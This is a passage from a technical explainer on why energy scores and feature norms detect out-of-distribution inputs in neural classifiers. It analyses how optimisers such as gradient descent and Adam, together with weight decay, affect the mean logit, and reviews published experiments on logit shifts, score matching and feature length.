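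Pixel values are bounded, which keeps Z finite for images, and Hein and colleagues say that their theorem does not directly apply to images for this reason. But the implied density can still be badly wrong. If the one-dimensional example allows only inputs between −10 and 10, the classifier's implied density is valid, but it places 86% of its probability within one unit of either end, where the true distribution places about a trillionth.

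Hein and colleagues tested whether the problem also occurs within the range of valid images. They took images of uniform noise and multiplied each by the smallest factor that made the network 99.9% confident. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the median factor was 8.1, which takes most pixels far outside the valid range. They then moved the pixels back into the range, and the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the resulting images. It was less confident on smoothed noise images that had not been scaled up, with an average confidence of 0.825, compared with 0.949 on CIFAR-10 test images.

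These experiments measured confidence, not L(x). Very high confidence requires large gaps between the logits, and large gaps raise L(x) unless the mean logit also falls.

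## How gradient descent settles what the loss leaves open

Whether the mean logit falls as the gaps grow depends on the training procedure. Cross-entropy does not constrain the mean logit, but a trained network computes specific logits for each input, so something other than the loss must determine their mean. It could be the initial weights, the rule for updating them, or an extra term such as weight decay, which shrinks the weights towards zero. A short calculation shows that ordinary gradient descent keeps the mean logit close to zero, which makes the energy a function of the class probabilities. With Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, the mean can drift.

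### What the updates to the classifier head preserve

The mean logit of an input is

w̄ · h(x) + b̄,

where w̄ is the average of the K class weight vectors and b̄ is the average bias. Since b̄ is the same for every input, it cannot change how the energy ranks them. Any difference in mean logit between two inputs comes from w̄ · h(x).

The derivative of the loss with respect to logit k is p_k − y_k, so the gradient with respect to the weight vector w_k is

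(p_k − y_k) h(x).

The gradients for the class weight vectors sum to (1 − 1) h(x) = 0, because the predicted probabilities and the one-hot label each sum to 1. If p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and class 1 is correct, a step of size η moves the three weight vectors by 0.4η h(x), −0.3η h(x) and −0.1η h(x). These moves cancel, so the average weight vector w̄ keeps its initial value. The same is true for every example, and therefore for any batch and any number of steps. The average bias also stays constant, because a bias acts like the weight on a feature that always equals one.

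*A Proof of Convergence of Multi-Class Logistic Regression Network* (2021) notes that if a network consists only of a softmax layer and its class weight vectors sum to zero at the start, they do so throughout training, apart from rounding errors. The paper recommends occasionally subtracting their average so that these errors cannot build up. It also observes that, among heads that differ only by the same vector added to every class's weights, the zero-sum head has the smallest total squared weight.

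Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré prove in *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) that a softmax layer has no other conservation laws. A conservation law here is a function of the weights that stays constant under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero, whatever the initial weights and the data. For a layer with m features and no biases, they find exactly m independent laws, one per feature, and each is the sum over the classes of the weights on that feature. These sums are the components of K w̄. The proof assumes that the gradients of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs span the whole output space as the label varies, which is true of the form of cross-entropy they use.

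A further theorem shows that when the softmax layer sits on top of a residual convolutional network, or a transformer without normalisation layers, the conservation laws that involve only the last layer are still these sums. Marcotte and colleagues also bound how far stochastic gradient descent can depart from a conservation law because its steps are finite. The bound is proportional to the size of the law's second derivatives. These are zero for a sum, so the sums are conserved exactly even with finite steps, as the cancellation above showed.

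The average vector w̄ also has no effect on the rest of the network. The gradient with respect to the features is Σ_k (p_k − y_k) w_k, and adding the same vector v to every w_k leaves it unchanged because the terms p_k − y_k sum to zero. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* that, without weight decay and in exact arithmetic, the average affects neither the predictions nor the course of training.

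Suppose we train a network twice on the same data in the same order, with the same initial weights except that the second run starts with v added to all K class weight vectors. The two networks make the same predictions after every step, but at the end their values of L(x) differ by v · h(x). Training does not undo the addition of v, so adding it before training can reorder inputs by L(x) just as adding it to a finished network does.

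### Weight decay, momentum and soft labels

Weight decay does undo it. In plain gradient descent with step size η and decay rate λ, the contributions from the loss cancel as before, and each step leaves

w̄ ← (1 − ηλ) w̄.

After n steps, weight decay has multiplied w̄ by about exp(−ηλn), which is 0.37 for η = 0.1, λ = 0.0001 and 100,000 steps. Marcotte and colleagues prove more generally that every conservation law that holds without weight decay has a counterpart with it, in which the weights are multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially to offset the decay. For the class weight vectors, this means that their sum shrinks exponentially towards zero.

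Momentum replaces the current gradient with a weighted sum of the current and past gradients. Each of these gradients sums to zero over the classes, so the weighted sum does too. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) gives this argument for language models. Momentum also speeds up the decay of w̄ if the weight-decay term is included in the weighted sum. With the common momentum setting of 0.9, w̄ shrinks ten times as fast, and the fraction of the initial average that remains in the example falls from 0.37 to about 0.00005.

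Label smoothing, which replaces the targets 1 and 0 with values such as 0.91 and 0.01, preserves the law because the targets still add up to one. *A Proof of Convergence of Multi-Class Logistic Regression Network* allows any such targets in its derivation. Chen, Wang and Chen (2021), in *Exploring the connection between knowledge distillation and logits matching*, show that the gradients also cancel in knowledge distillation, where one network learns to reproduce another's class probabilities.

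They also claim that the mean of the logits keeps its initial value throughout training. That would be true if the gradient steps acted on the logits directly, but in a network the steps act on the weights. Although w̄ does not change, w̄ · h(x) changes whenever the features of x change, so the claim is guaranteed to hold only if w̄ is zero.

### Why Adam can shift all the logits

Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of its squared gradient. It therefore moves weights with small gradients almost as far as weights with large ones, and the updates to the head's K weight vectors no longer sum to zero.

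The effect is easiest to see in a simplified version of Adam that Marcotte and colleagues analyse, which moves every weight by the same amount η against the sign of its gradient. Suppose there are ten classes and some feature is positive for the current example. The true class's weight on that feature rises by η, and the other nine weights fall by η. The sum of the ten weights drops by 8η, whereas plain gradient descent would leave it unchanged. Averaging over a batch weakens the effect, but a feature active for only one class still tends to produce one rise and nine falls. With two classes, the gradients are always equal and opposite, so Adam preserves the sum.

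Most of the measurements come from language models, whose classes are the possible next tokens. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that Adam's running average of squared gradients is roughly proportional to how often a token occurs, so Adam scales up the updates for rare tokens. They trained nine pairs of models with 125 to 760 million parameters. One model in each pair used standard Adam, and the other used a variant that restores the cancellation by giving all tokens the same denominator.

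After training with standard Adam, w̄ had a length between 0.81 and 2.14, or 63% to 82% of the average length of a token's own vector. With the variant, its length was between 0.01 and 0.11, at most 3% of the average. In the smallest model with standard Adam, the length grew from 1.10 to 1.58 to 2.14 as the training data increased from 5 to 10 to 20 billion tokens. The test losses within a pair differed by at most 0.06. Changing only the denominators removed nearly all of the shift, which is good evidence that the optimiser caused it.

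Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues changed the optimiser for the head alone. The size of the logits stayed almost flat when they trained the head by gradient descent with momentum, but kept growing with Adam. In small models with 32-bit arithmetic in the head, training remained stable despite this growth with all five random seeds. With 16-bit arithmetic in the head, the loss eventually rose and did not recover. The drift affected the loss only through rounding errors, which arise because a format with few digits cannot accurately represent small differences between large logits. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) concludes that monitoring cross-entropy cannot reveal a drift shared by all the logits.

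Weight decay is also a weaker remedy under Adam, because each step can add to w̄ as well as shrink it. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, measured mean logits across a range of learning rates. The mean diverged at high rates, and weight decay reduced this only slightly. Subtracting w̄ from every token's vector after each step kept the mean at zero. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023), however, weight decay prevented the divergence in the larger models. Without it, the logits became very negative towards the end of training.

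The drift is not always downwards. *Weak-Driven Learning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports logit statistics for Qwen3-4B-Base, a language model with about four billion parameters, on 200 examples from the paper's training data. The mean logit was 3.65 before ordinary fine-tuning and 2.87 after. These averages over many inputs show that a trained model's mean logit need not be near zero, but they don't show how much it varies between inputs, and ranking inputs depends on that variation.

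### The size of the mean logit after gradient descent

For an image classifier whose head was trained by gradient descent, the mean logit can be estimated from the initial weights. Suppose there are 1,000 classes and 2,048 features, the feature norm is 30, and each initial weight is drawn uniformly between −1/√2048 and 1/√2048, a common default. Each weight then has a standard deviation of 0.0128. Averaging over the classes divides this by √1000, so each component of w̄ has a standard deviation of 0.0004. Multiplying by the feature norm gives the standard deviation of w̄ · h(x), so the mean logit is typically about 0.01 in magnitude.

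Training changes the features but does not tend to align them with w̄, because w̄ does not affect how they develop. This argument is exact if the initial weights are normally distributed, because their average is then statistically independent of their differences from it, and only those differences affect the features. The typical size of the mean logit therefore stays at about 0.01, and weight decay reduces it further. Perfect alignment would give a mean logit of 0.55, since w̄ has a length of about 0.018.

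The mean logit is larger with fewer classes because it averages fewer logits. With ten classes, 512 features and the same feature norm, it would typically be 0.24 before any weight decay. This is still small compared with the energy difference of 4.08 in Liu and colleagues' two-image example.

These figures are calculated, not measured. Chen, Wang and Chen do report mean logits for four residual networks on CIFAR-100, with absolute values between 0.00001 and 0.025, but they present them as a check on initialisation. Each is also an average over 6,000 random seeds, so positive and negative values cancel. A single trained network could have a mean logit further from zero.

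### What the energy measures when the mean logit is zero

The next steps, like the estimate of 0.01 and the worked examples for momentum and Adam, are direct calculations from the formulas and do not come from the papers cited. They start from the earlier identity:

L(x) = mean logit − (1/K) Σ_k log p(k | x).

The sum on the right is closely related to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise. From the uniform distribution, which gives each class a probability of 1/K, to the softmax probabilities, it is

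KL(uniform ‖ softmax) = Σ_k (1/K) log [(1/K) / p(k | x)] = −log K − (1/K) Σ_k log p(k | x).

If the mean logit is zero, therefore,

L(x) = log K + KL(uniform ‖ softmax).

The logits 4, −2 and −2 provide a check. The left side is log(e⁴ + 2e⁻²) = 4.005. The right side is also 4.005, because log 3 is 1.099 and the class probabilities of 0.9951, 0.0025 and 0.0025 give a KL divergence of 2.906.

The energy of such a network contains no information beyond the class probabilities, as was the case for separately stored logits that start at zero. With shared weights, a step on one image can change the features of another, but if w̄ is zero, this does not change the other image's mean logit. The extra degree of freedom in which Grathwohl and colleagues stored a density therefore carries no information. A longer feature vector can still raise L(x), but only by making the class probabilities more extreme.

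The energy may still correlate with density, for instance if the network makes less confident predictions on rarer inputs. The correlation then comes from the class probabilities, and other scores based on them could also correlate with density.

Label smoothing shows especially clearly how L(x) can lose information about how common an image is. If a ten-class network has zero-mean logits and matches the smoothed targets of 0.91 and 0.01 exactly, L(x) is 4.15 for every training image.

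### Which probabilities the energy uses

The maximum softmax probability depends only on the leading class, whereas the KL divergence averages the logarithms of all K probabilities with equal weight, so tiny probabilities affect it strongly. For example, the three-class predictions (0.99, 0.005, 0.005) and (0.99, 0.00999, 0.00001) have the same maximum softmax probability, but if the mean logits are zero, L(x) is 3.54 for the first and 5.38 for the second. The second input counts as much more familiar because the network gives one of the wrong classes a probability of only 0.00001.

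When one logit dominates, L(x) is nearly equal to it. With a mean of zero, that logit is also the distance between the leading class and the average class. Confidence depends mainly on the distance to the closest rival. The two scores can therefore disagree, as with these ten-class inputs, which both have a mean logit of zero:

| | Logits | Maximum softmax probability | L(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 9, 8, and eight of −2.125 | 0.73 | 9.31 |
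| Input B | 5, and nine of −0.556 | 0.97 | 5.03 |

Input A might be an animal that could be either a cat or a dog but is clearly not a ship. Softmax confidence ranks it as less familiar than B, while the energy ranks it as more familiar. The energy's ranking may well be better for detecting unfamiliar inputs, since ambiguity between two known classes does not make an image foreign to the training data. The energy could therefore outperform softmax confidence for a reason that does not involve density.

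In the two-image example, L(x) was 11.19 for the CIFAR-10 image and 7.11 for the house number. Suppose that the mean logit is zero for both images and that the nine logits below the largest are equal. If the largest is t, the others are −t/9, and

L(x) = log(exp(t) + 9 exp(−t/9)).

Solving for t and converting to probabilities gives confidences of about 0.99996 for the CIFAR-10 image and 0.997 for the house number. An uneven spread among the other nine logits would lower both, which fits the reported 0.99 for the house number. The probability left for the other classes is about 0.00004 and 0.003 respectively, a ratio of more than 90. So the class probabilities alone can produce an energy gap of 4.08, and rounding the confidences to two decimals hides most of the difference.

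With the other nine logits equal, L(x) increases with confidence, so both scores would rank any set of such images in the same order. In 32-bit arithmetic, though, the rankings can differ, because a computed confidence becomes exactly 1 once the leftover probability falls below about 6 in 100 million. For these ten-class logits, that happens when L(x) is about 17. Above this value, all the images tie on softmax confidence, but L(x) can still rank them.

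## Experiments on what shifts all the logits together

The estimate that a 1,000-class network's mean logit is typically about 0.01 depends on assumptions about its initial weights and its optimiser. Experiments by two groups in 2020 and 2021 help to check it. Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues looked for properties of an image that go with a shift shared by all its logits (*Understanding invariance via feedforward inversion of discriminatively trained classifiers*, 2021). Srinivas and Fleuret changed the density that the logits imply and measured the effect on the logits' gradients.

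### Images rebuilt from shifted logits

Teterwak and colleagues studied how much information about an image remains in a classifier's logits. They computed the logits of images from ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, and trained a second network, the generator, to reconstruct each image from its logits alone. Their classifiers included two residual networks with 152 layers, one trained normally and one robust, meaning trained to resist adversarial examples (images with small pixel changes chosen to cause a wrong answer). The robust network came from Qin, Martens and colleagues' *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019).

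The generator produced images of 64 by 64 pixels. The team trained it against a discriminator, a network that checked whether an image looked real and fitted the logits. The generator also received random noise, which supplied details missing from the logits, such as whether a dog faces left or right. The rebuilt images kept colours, textures and often a recognisable object, but they were far from perfect. When the team passed rebuilt versions of correctly classified images back through the classifier, they received the same class as the originals 54% of the time for the robust network and 49% for the standard one.

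This much detail does not require any information in the mean logit, since the class probabilities could carry all of it.

To test the mean logit, Teterwak and colleagues added the same constant to all the logits of an image, kept the noise fixed and reconstructed the image. For the robust network, they used constants of −0.30, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.30. The shifts mainly changed contrast and sharpness, with subtle effects on shape. In one hockey scene, three players merged into one at the larger shifts. For the standard network, they used only constants from −0.10 to 0.10, because the reconstructions lost meaningful content outside that range. Positive shifts changed some colours, and large negative shifts suppressed content.

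These pictures are hard to interpret because the generator was trained only on unshifted logits. If the mean logit barely varies between real images, a vector shifted by 0.30 is unlike anything in the generator's training data, and the change in contrast could be an artifact of how the generator extrapolates. The narrow usable range for the standard network is consistent with this explanation.

### Fitting the shift after changing the image

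A reverse test avoids the generator. Teterwak and colleagues multiplied an image's pixel values by a brightness factor, computed the new logits and looked for the single number c that best maps them back:

original logits ≈ new logits + c.

They fitted c separately for each image and averaged the results at each brightness. If "best" means least squares, the usual choice, then

c = mean logit of the original image − mean logit of the changed image.

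For example, if the logits change from (5, 1, 0) to (4.5, 0.9, −0.3), they fall by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3. The mean logit falls from 2.0 to 1.7, so c is 0.3. If a network's mean logit were exactly zero for every image, c would always be zero.

It was not zero in either network:

| Change to the image | Robust network | Standard network |
|---|---|---|
| More brightness | c rises | c peaks and then falls; a much weaker relationship |
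| More sharpness | c rises | c rises, but by much less |

The mean logits of both networks therefore vary with the appearance of the image. They cannot be exactly zero for every image, but they could still be small.

The direction of the effect is less certain. By the equation, a positive c means that the logits fell, so brightening or sharpening an image would lower the robust network's mean logit and, if the class probabilities stayed the same, make the image count as less familiar. But Teterwak and colleagues also fitted a scale factor in the same way, where the original logits equal the new ones times the factor, and it too rose with sharpness. That would mean sharper images have smaller logits and less confident predictions. From their generator experiments, they concluded the opposite, that the robust network is less confident about blurry, low-contrast images, so the equations may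 be printed the wrong way round.

### Whether training causes the link

Softmax cancels shifts common to all the logits, so the loss does not reward a network for connecting them with contrast or sharpness. Teterwak and colleagues concluded that the connection "must thus be an inductive bias of the training procedure", meaning a tendency to reach some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. They are right to exclude the loss, but some of the remaining explanations have little to do with training.

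With w̄ the average class weight vector, as before, c equals

w̄ · (h(original) − h(changed)).

Brightening an image changes the features of almost any network, so the effect requires only a non-zero w̄. An untrained network with random weights would show it too. If w̄ is left over from the initial weights, its direction is random, and brightness might raise the mean logit in one network and lower it in another trained from a different random seed. Testing one robust network and one standard network isn't enough to tell a general tendency from an accident of the seed.

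The robust training objective contains extra terms, but they are all built from the cross-entropy loss at various inputs, so under gradient descent only weight decay changes w̄. For an ImageNet network meant to resist pixel changes of up to 4/255, Qin and colleagues used batches of 512, a weight penalty of 0.0001 and a learning rate that started at 0.1 and fell tenfold after 35, 70 and 95 of the 100 passes through the data. If we treat the penalty as the decay rate, plain gradient descent would leave about 38% of the initial w̄. With momentum of 0.9, the value they give for their CIFAR-10 networks, about 0.006% would remain.

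The initial weights could explain a small effect in the first case but not in the second, where something else must have moved w̄, perhaps an optimiser like Adam. The simplest check would be to calculate w̄ from the stored weights. Subtracting it from every class's weight vector should reduce c to zero for every image without changing any predictions.

### How much the shifts matter for the energy

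Shifting every logit by 0.30 changes L(x) by exactly 0.30. The CIFAR-10 image and the house number image that Liu and colleagues compared differed in energy by 4.08, so the largest shift is about 7% of that gap for the robust network and about 2% for the standard network. The CIFAR-100 pair that Akhavan Attar and colleagues compared differed by 18.41. The comparison is rough because these gaps come from other networks and datasets, but shifts of this size would mostly reorder images whose energies were already close.

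The experimenters also chose the values 0.30 and 0.10, which do not measure how much the mean logit varies between real photographs. Both values are large compared with the earlier estimate of 0.01 for a typical mean logit.

Contrast could affect the energy much more through the class probabilities than through a shift in all the logits. Teterwak and colleagues also multiplied all the logits by factors from about 0.5 to 2. For the robust network, this too changed contrast and sharpness, and almost nothing else. Take an image whose largest logit is 10 and whose other 999 logits are equal, with the mean of all 1,000 at zero. Its L(x) is 10.04. Halving the logits lowers this to 7.04 and doubling them raises it to 20.00, a range of about 13. Shifting the logits by −0.30 to 0.30 changes L(x) over a range of only 0.6. So a network can have a mean logit close to zero and still give blurry images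 a different energy from sharp ones.

### Common shifts in recent language models

In more recent measurements on language models, w̄ is clearly not zero. In *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*, Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026) took the heads of seven trained language models and subtracted a multiple t of w̄ from every token's weight vector. At full precision the predictions stayed the same, as they must. They then rounded the weights to four bits, which makes a model cheaper to run, and measured the KL divergence between the original predictions and those of the rounded head.

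For Phi-4-mini with the simplest rounding method, the divergence was 1.23 with no subtraction, 0.81 with t = 1 and 0.35 with t = 4. If w̄ had been zero, every t would have given the same weights and therefore the same rounding errors. At t = 4 the average weight vector is −3w̄, so, ignoring any bias, each input's mean logit is multiplied by −3. At full precision the model still predicts exactly the same text, but an energy detector could rank its inputs very differently.

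Stollenwerk and colleagues found that w̄ also aligned with the features in training runs that were prone to diverge. This alignment makes the mean logit larger than it would be if w̄ pointed in a random direction. Adam could produce the alignment because it computes its updates to w̄ from the features. Unlike the brightness test, none of these measurements relate the mean logit to properties of the input.

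### Changing the density that the logits imply

Srinivas and Fleuret had conjectured that ordinary training accidentally brings the implied density close to the true one, which would explain why the logits' gradients look orderly. They tested the idea through the score, which is the gradient of a log density with respect to the input. If the logits are log densities up to a constant, the gradient of f_i(x) is the score of class i, and the unknown Z drops out. Score matching, a method that Hyvärinen introduced in 2005, trains a model's score to match that of the data. The true score is unknown, but integration by parts gives

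E ½‖∇ log p_model − ∇ log p_data‖² = E [tr(∇² log p_model) + ½‖∇ log p_model‖²] + constant,

where E is the average over the data and tr(∇² log p_model) is the sum of the second derivatives over all pixels. The right-hand side needs only samples. Minimising it makes the log density curve downwards and have a small slope at the training images, as it would near a peak.

Second derivatives are expensive to compute for thousands of pixels. Srinivas and Fleuret instead estimated their sum from the average change in the logit when they added a little random noise v of variance σ² to each pixel:

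tr(∇² f_i(x)) ≈ (2/σ²) E [f_i(x + v) − f_i(x)].

Unlike cross-entropy, this penalty depends on the logit itself, so adding the same input-dependent amount to every logit changes it. They also added a small term to stop the model from placing an infinitely sharp peak on each training image.

The experiment used four versions of an 18-layer residual network, trained on CIFAR-100 using gradient descent with momentum. The first had ordinary training, and the second had score matching. The third used "anti-score-matching", which rewarded the opposite curvature to make the implied density worse. The fourth had only a penalty on the size of the logit's gradient.

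| Training | Test accuracy | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

For the last column, they started from random inputs, changed the pixels to increase one class's logit, and used a separately trained classifier to predict each resulting image's class. None of the images looked realistic, though those from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks were smoother.

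Another test measured the ratio of a noisy copy's implied density to that of the real image. Z cancels, so the ratio is exp(f_i(x + η) − f_i(x)) for noise η. The ordinary network gave the noisy copies a higher density than the real images. Anti-score-matching made this worse, while score matching and the gradient penalty improved it.

This result bears on the energy because f_i(x) = log p(i | x) + L(x). When the network already gives the correct class a probability close to one, log p(i | x) has almost no room to rise, so a higher logit means a higher L(x). An energy detector would then rank the noisy copy as more in-distribution than the photograph. The reported ratios are averages over the dataset, so a minority of images with large increases could produce them. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with an implied density close to that of the data.

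### What the gradients show about ordinary training

The gradients improved along with the implied density. Srinivas and Fleuret used each network's gradients to rank the pixels of an image by importance, replaced the least important ones with the image's mean pixel value and measured the loss of accuracy. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall slowly. The score-matched and gradient-penalised networks lost the least accuracy, and the anti-score-matched network lost the most.

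Some networks might be less sensitive to missing pixels, so they repeated the test on the ordinary network using all four sets of rankings. The rankings from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks worked better than the ordinary network's own.

These interventions support a link between the implied density and the gradients, but they don't show that ordinary training produces a good density. The gradient penalty does not target a density, and on its own it would favour logits that are the same for every image. Yet images generated from models trained with it were recognised more often than those from score matching. Across 20 score-matching settings, the share of images recognised ranged from 0.97% to 85.64%, and seven settings did worse than ordinary training. Scores on this test may depend more on smooth gradients than on an accurate density. Srinivas and Fleuret did not settle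 why the penalty worked so well, and suggested that gradient descent might itself implicitly penalise gradient size.

The near-zero mean logit expected after gradient descent offers a simpler account of why ordinary gradients are not arbitrary. If the mean is zero,

f_i(x) = (1/K) Σ_k [f_i(x) − f_k(x)].

Every difference on the right follows from the class probabilities, so the gradient of f_i shows which pixel changes favour class i over the average class. The gradient can therefore have visible structure whether or not the logits resemble a density. This does not explain why the gradients are so smooth. Srinivas and Fleuret note that a tiny, rapid ripple in a function can change its gradient greatly while barely changing its value.

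*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) later compared gradients with the score more directly, using independent estimates of the data's score and three methods of making networks robust. The similarity between gradients and score rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then declined. Weakly robust networks did not have well-aligned gradients. Since ordinary training usually gives little robustness, this counts against the conjecture about ordinary training. The paper measured similarity with LPIPS, which estimates how alike two pictures look to people. However, gradients can look right and still have the wrong lengths, and the difference in energy between two images depends on both the direction and length of the gradients.

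## Experiments on feature norm and familiar features

Two images can differ in energy only if their feature vectors differ. Writing each logit in terms of two lengths and an angle shows which differences matter:

f_k(x) = |w_k| |h(x)| cos θ_k + b_k.

Here |h(x)| is the feature norm, and θ_k is the angle between h(x) and the weight vector w_k. An image can have a large logit because its feature vector is long or points in nearly the same direction as a class's weight vector.

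### Length and direction

The table shows four possible feature vectors for a ten-class classifier with no biases. The classifier's weight vectors have length 1, are equally far apart and sum to zero. Any part of a feature vector that does not lie along w_1 is at right angles to all ten weight vectors.

| Feature norm | Cosine with w_1 | Largest logit | Maximum softmax probability | L(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
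| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.966 | 5.03 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.9999 | 10.00 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.966 | 5.03 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 2.30 |

Doubling the length of a well-aligned vector raises L(x) from 5.03 to 10.00, and then turning the longer vector until its cosine is 0.5 brings L(x) back to 5.03. A vector at right angles to every class gives all the classes the same score, so L(x) is log 10 at any length.

The energy alone can't show whether a difference comes from the length of the features or their angle to the weight vectors. In Liu and colleagues' example, L(x) was 1.57 times as high for the CIFAR-10 image as for the house number. Ignoring biases and differences between weight vectors, the CIFAR-10 image's features could be 1.57 times as long at the same angle, or the two images' features could be equally long with cosines of 0.80 and 0.51.

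Without biases, stretching h(x) changes L(x) at a rate of Σ_k p(k | x) f_k(x). This is an average of the logits that gives the larger ones more weight, so it is never below the mean logit. If the mean logit is zero, as gradient descent tends to make it, stretching h(x) raises L(x) unless all the logits are equal.

Cross-entropy itself does not guarantee that L(x) rises as the features grow. Elflein's proof about negative weights shows that a head that makes the same predictions can have an L(x) that falls instead.

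The usual link between long features and low energy therefore depends on how training sets the average weight vector. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) reports that the class weights on each feature summed to almost exactly zero in the network it studied, and attributes this to small initial weights and weight decay. This supports the earlier calculation that the mean logit should stay near zero.

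### What the loss requires of feature length

Multiplying the features of a training image by t, again without biases, gives

loss = log Σ_k exp(t (f_k(x) − f_y(x))).

If the true class has the largest logit, the exponents for the other classes are negative, and the loss falls towards zero as t grows. With logits of 2, 1 and 0 and class 1 correct, the loss is 0.41 at the original length, 0.14 at double and 0.05 at triple. If class 2 is correct, the loss rises from 1.41 to 2.14 and then 3.05. Gradient steps therefore tend to lengthen the features of correctly classified training images, and to shorten or turn the features of misclassified ones.

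The loss does not constrain the features of images from outside the training distribution. If unfamiliar images do have features with small norms, it must be because of how the network generalises.

Even for training images, the loss does not fully determine the norm of h(x), because a ten-class network with hundreds of features has many directions in which h(x) can grow without changing any class probability. If the class weight vectors sum to zero, this growth does not change the energy either.

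### Known and novel classes during training

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) tracked feature norms during training in *Open-Set Recognition*. They trained a small convolutional network, with no biases in the head, on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They compared the average feature norm of test images from these classes with that of images from the four held-out classes. One version of the network had 128 features, and another had two, which made it possible to plot every image's feature vector.

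At the start of training, the known and novel classes had similar feature norms in both versions. As training went on, the norms grew much more for the known classes than for the novel ones, and the class weight vectors also lengthened, despite weight decay.

Their explanation is that networks learn to give short features to images they can't classify confidently. With two features, the class weight vectors spread out around a circle, so almost any long feature vector strongly favours one class, and only a short one gives an uncertain prediction. With 128 features, a long vector can also give an uncertain prediction, for example by being at right angles to all the weight vectors, but the novel classes still had shorter features. If the network processes novel images in the same way as difficult training images, it will give them short features too.

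Vaze and colleagues also used the feature norm by itself as a detection score and found it performed "remarkably well" for such a simple measure. They preferred the largest logit, which is close to L(x) when one class dominates. On the CIFAR-10 task, the largest logit reached an average AUROC of 0.936, compared with 0.901 for the maximum softmax probability.

They attribute this advantage to softmax cancelling the length of the features, which is not quite right because softmax cancels a common shift in the logits, not a common factor. In the table above, doubling the norm raised the maximum softmax probability from 0.966 to 0.9999. The maximum probability therefore still depends on length, but it varies only within a narrow range just below 1, and other differences between images can easily outweigh this effect.

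They also used the norms to explain their main result, a correlation of 0.95 between a classifier's accuracy on known classes and its AUROC for detecting novel ones. Their explanation was that a more accurate network can safely give features with large norms to more images. Some of this correlation must come from the datasets, since both measures are high on easy ones. But the correlation was at least as strong within a single family of residual networks on ImageNet, where the dataset did not vary.

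Park, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, object that cross-entropy does not always lengthen features. In a network they trained with weight decay, the norms fell overall, yet in-distribution images still had longer features than OOD images. This rules out growth as a general rule, but the objection is weaker against a relative version of the argument, in which weight decay shrinks all the features and the loss counteracts this most strongly for images that the network classifies correctly.

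### The norm as the largest logit of a hidden classifier

Park and colleagues offer a different explanation. Take the last hidden layer and replace each weight in the head with its sign, +1 or −1. The result is a cruder classifier, whose logit for class k is

Σ_i b_ki h_i(x),

where b_ki is the sign of class k's weight on feature i. Suppose that an image has the features 3, 2, 0 and 1. If class 1 has the signs +, +, − and +, its hidden logit is 3 + 2 − 0 + 1 = 6. This is also the ℓ1 norm of the features, a measure of length that adds up their absolute values. If class 2 has the signs −, +, + and −, its hidden logit is −2. The norm equals a class's hidden logit whenever that class has a positive weight on every active feature, and otherwise the norm is larger.

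The same construction works for earlier layers. For any one image, the remaining layers of a ReLU network act like a single matrix, and the signs of its entries define the hidden classifier. The proof covers fully connected networks without biases. It also assumes that training has aligned each image's features with the weights of its true class, and turned them away from the other classes, strongly enough for the signs to match.

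The step from this result to OOD detection is weaker. Park and colleagues rely on earlier theories for the premise that OOD images produce low confidence, and those theories hold only under certain conditions. Hein and colleagues proved that the confidence of ReLU networks can approach 1 far from the training data. The signs must also match for the OOD image, because a small hidden logit does not by itself imply a small norm. An image that activates features of several classes could have a large norm and no large hidden logit.

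They tested the derivation on a five-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. During training, the hidden classifiers became more accurate, and the gap between the feature norm and the largest hidden logit shrank.

A more revealing experiment varied the labels. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 images with five kinds of label, and tested whether the feature norm could separate these images from six OOD datasets:

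| Labels | Separates OOD images from training images | Separates OOD images from new CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|---|
| Object categories | Yes | Yes |
| A separate class for each image | Yes | No |
| A separate class for each image and its altered copies | Yes | Yes |
| Two classes assigned at random | Yes | No |
| The same class for every image | No | No |

The network trained on random labels produced features with a large norm for images it had memorised, but not for new images from the same distribution. Density cannot explain the difference, because the training and test images came from the same density. The norm seems to depend on what the network had to tell apart. When the labels group similar images together, the features it learns to distinguish the groups also respond to new images of the same kind.

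Park and colleagues also report how well the norm works alone. These are average AUROCs on two networks, one trained on ImageNet and one on CIFAR-10:

| Score | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.904 | 0.867 |
| ℓ1 norm | 0.580 | 0.924 |
| ℓ1 norm divided by the number of active features | 0.923 | 0.949 |

On CIFAR-10, the norm alone did better than the energy. On ImageNet it was not much better than chance, while the energy worked well, so most of the energy's success there must have come from the direction of the features. One caution is that the ImageNet network learned its features with a contrastive loss, which compares images with one another, and its head was fitted afterwards. A network trained with cross-entropy from the start might behave differently. (The largest logit came within 0.004 of the energy on both networks, so results for one should carry over fairly well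 to the other.)

### Missing familiar features

Dividing by the number of active features helps because in-distribution images activate fewer features. This seems to conflict with a measurement by Dietterich and Guyer, who counted the features with activations above 1 in a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes. Images from the known classes had about ten such features, while those from the four novel classes had about six. But the two counts use different thresholds, and both results could hold if familiar images activate a few features strongly and unfamiliar images activate many features weakly.

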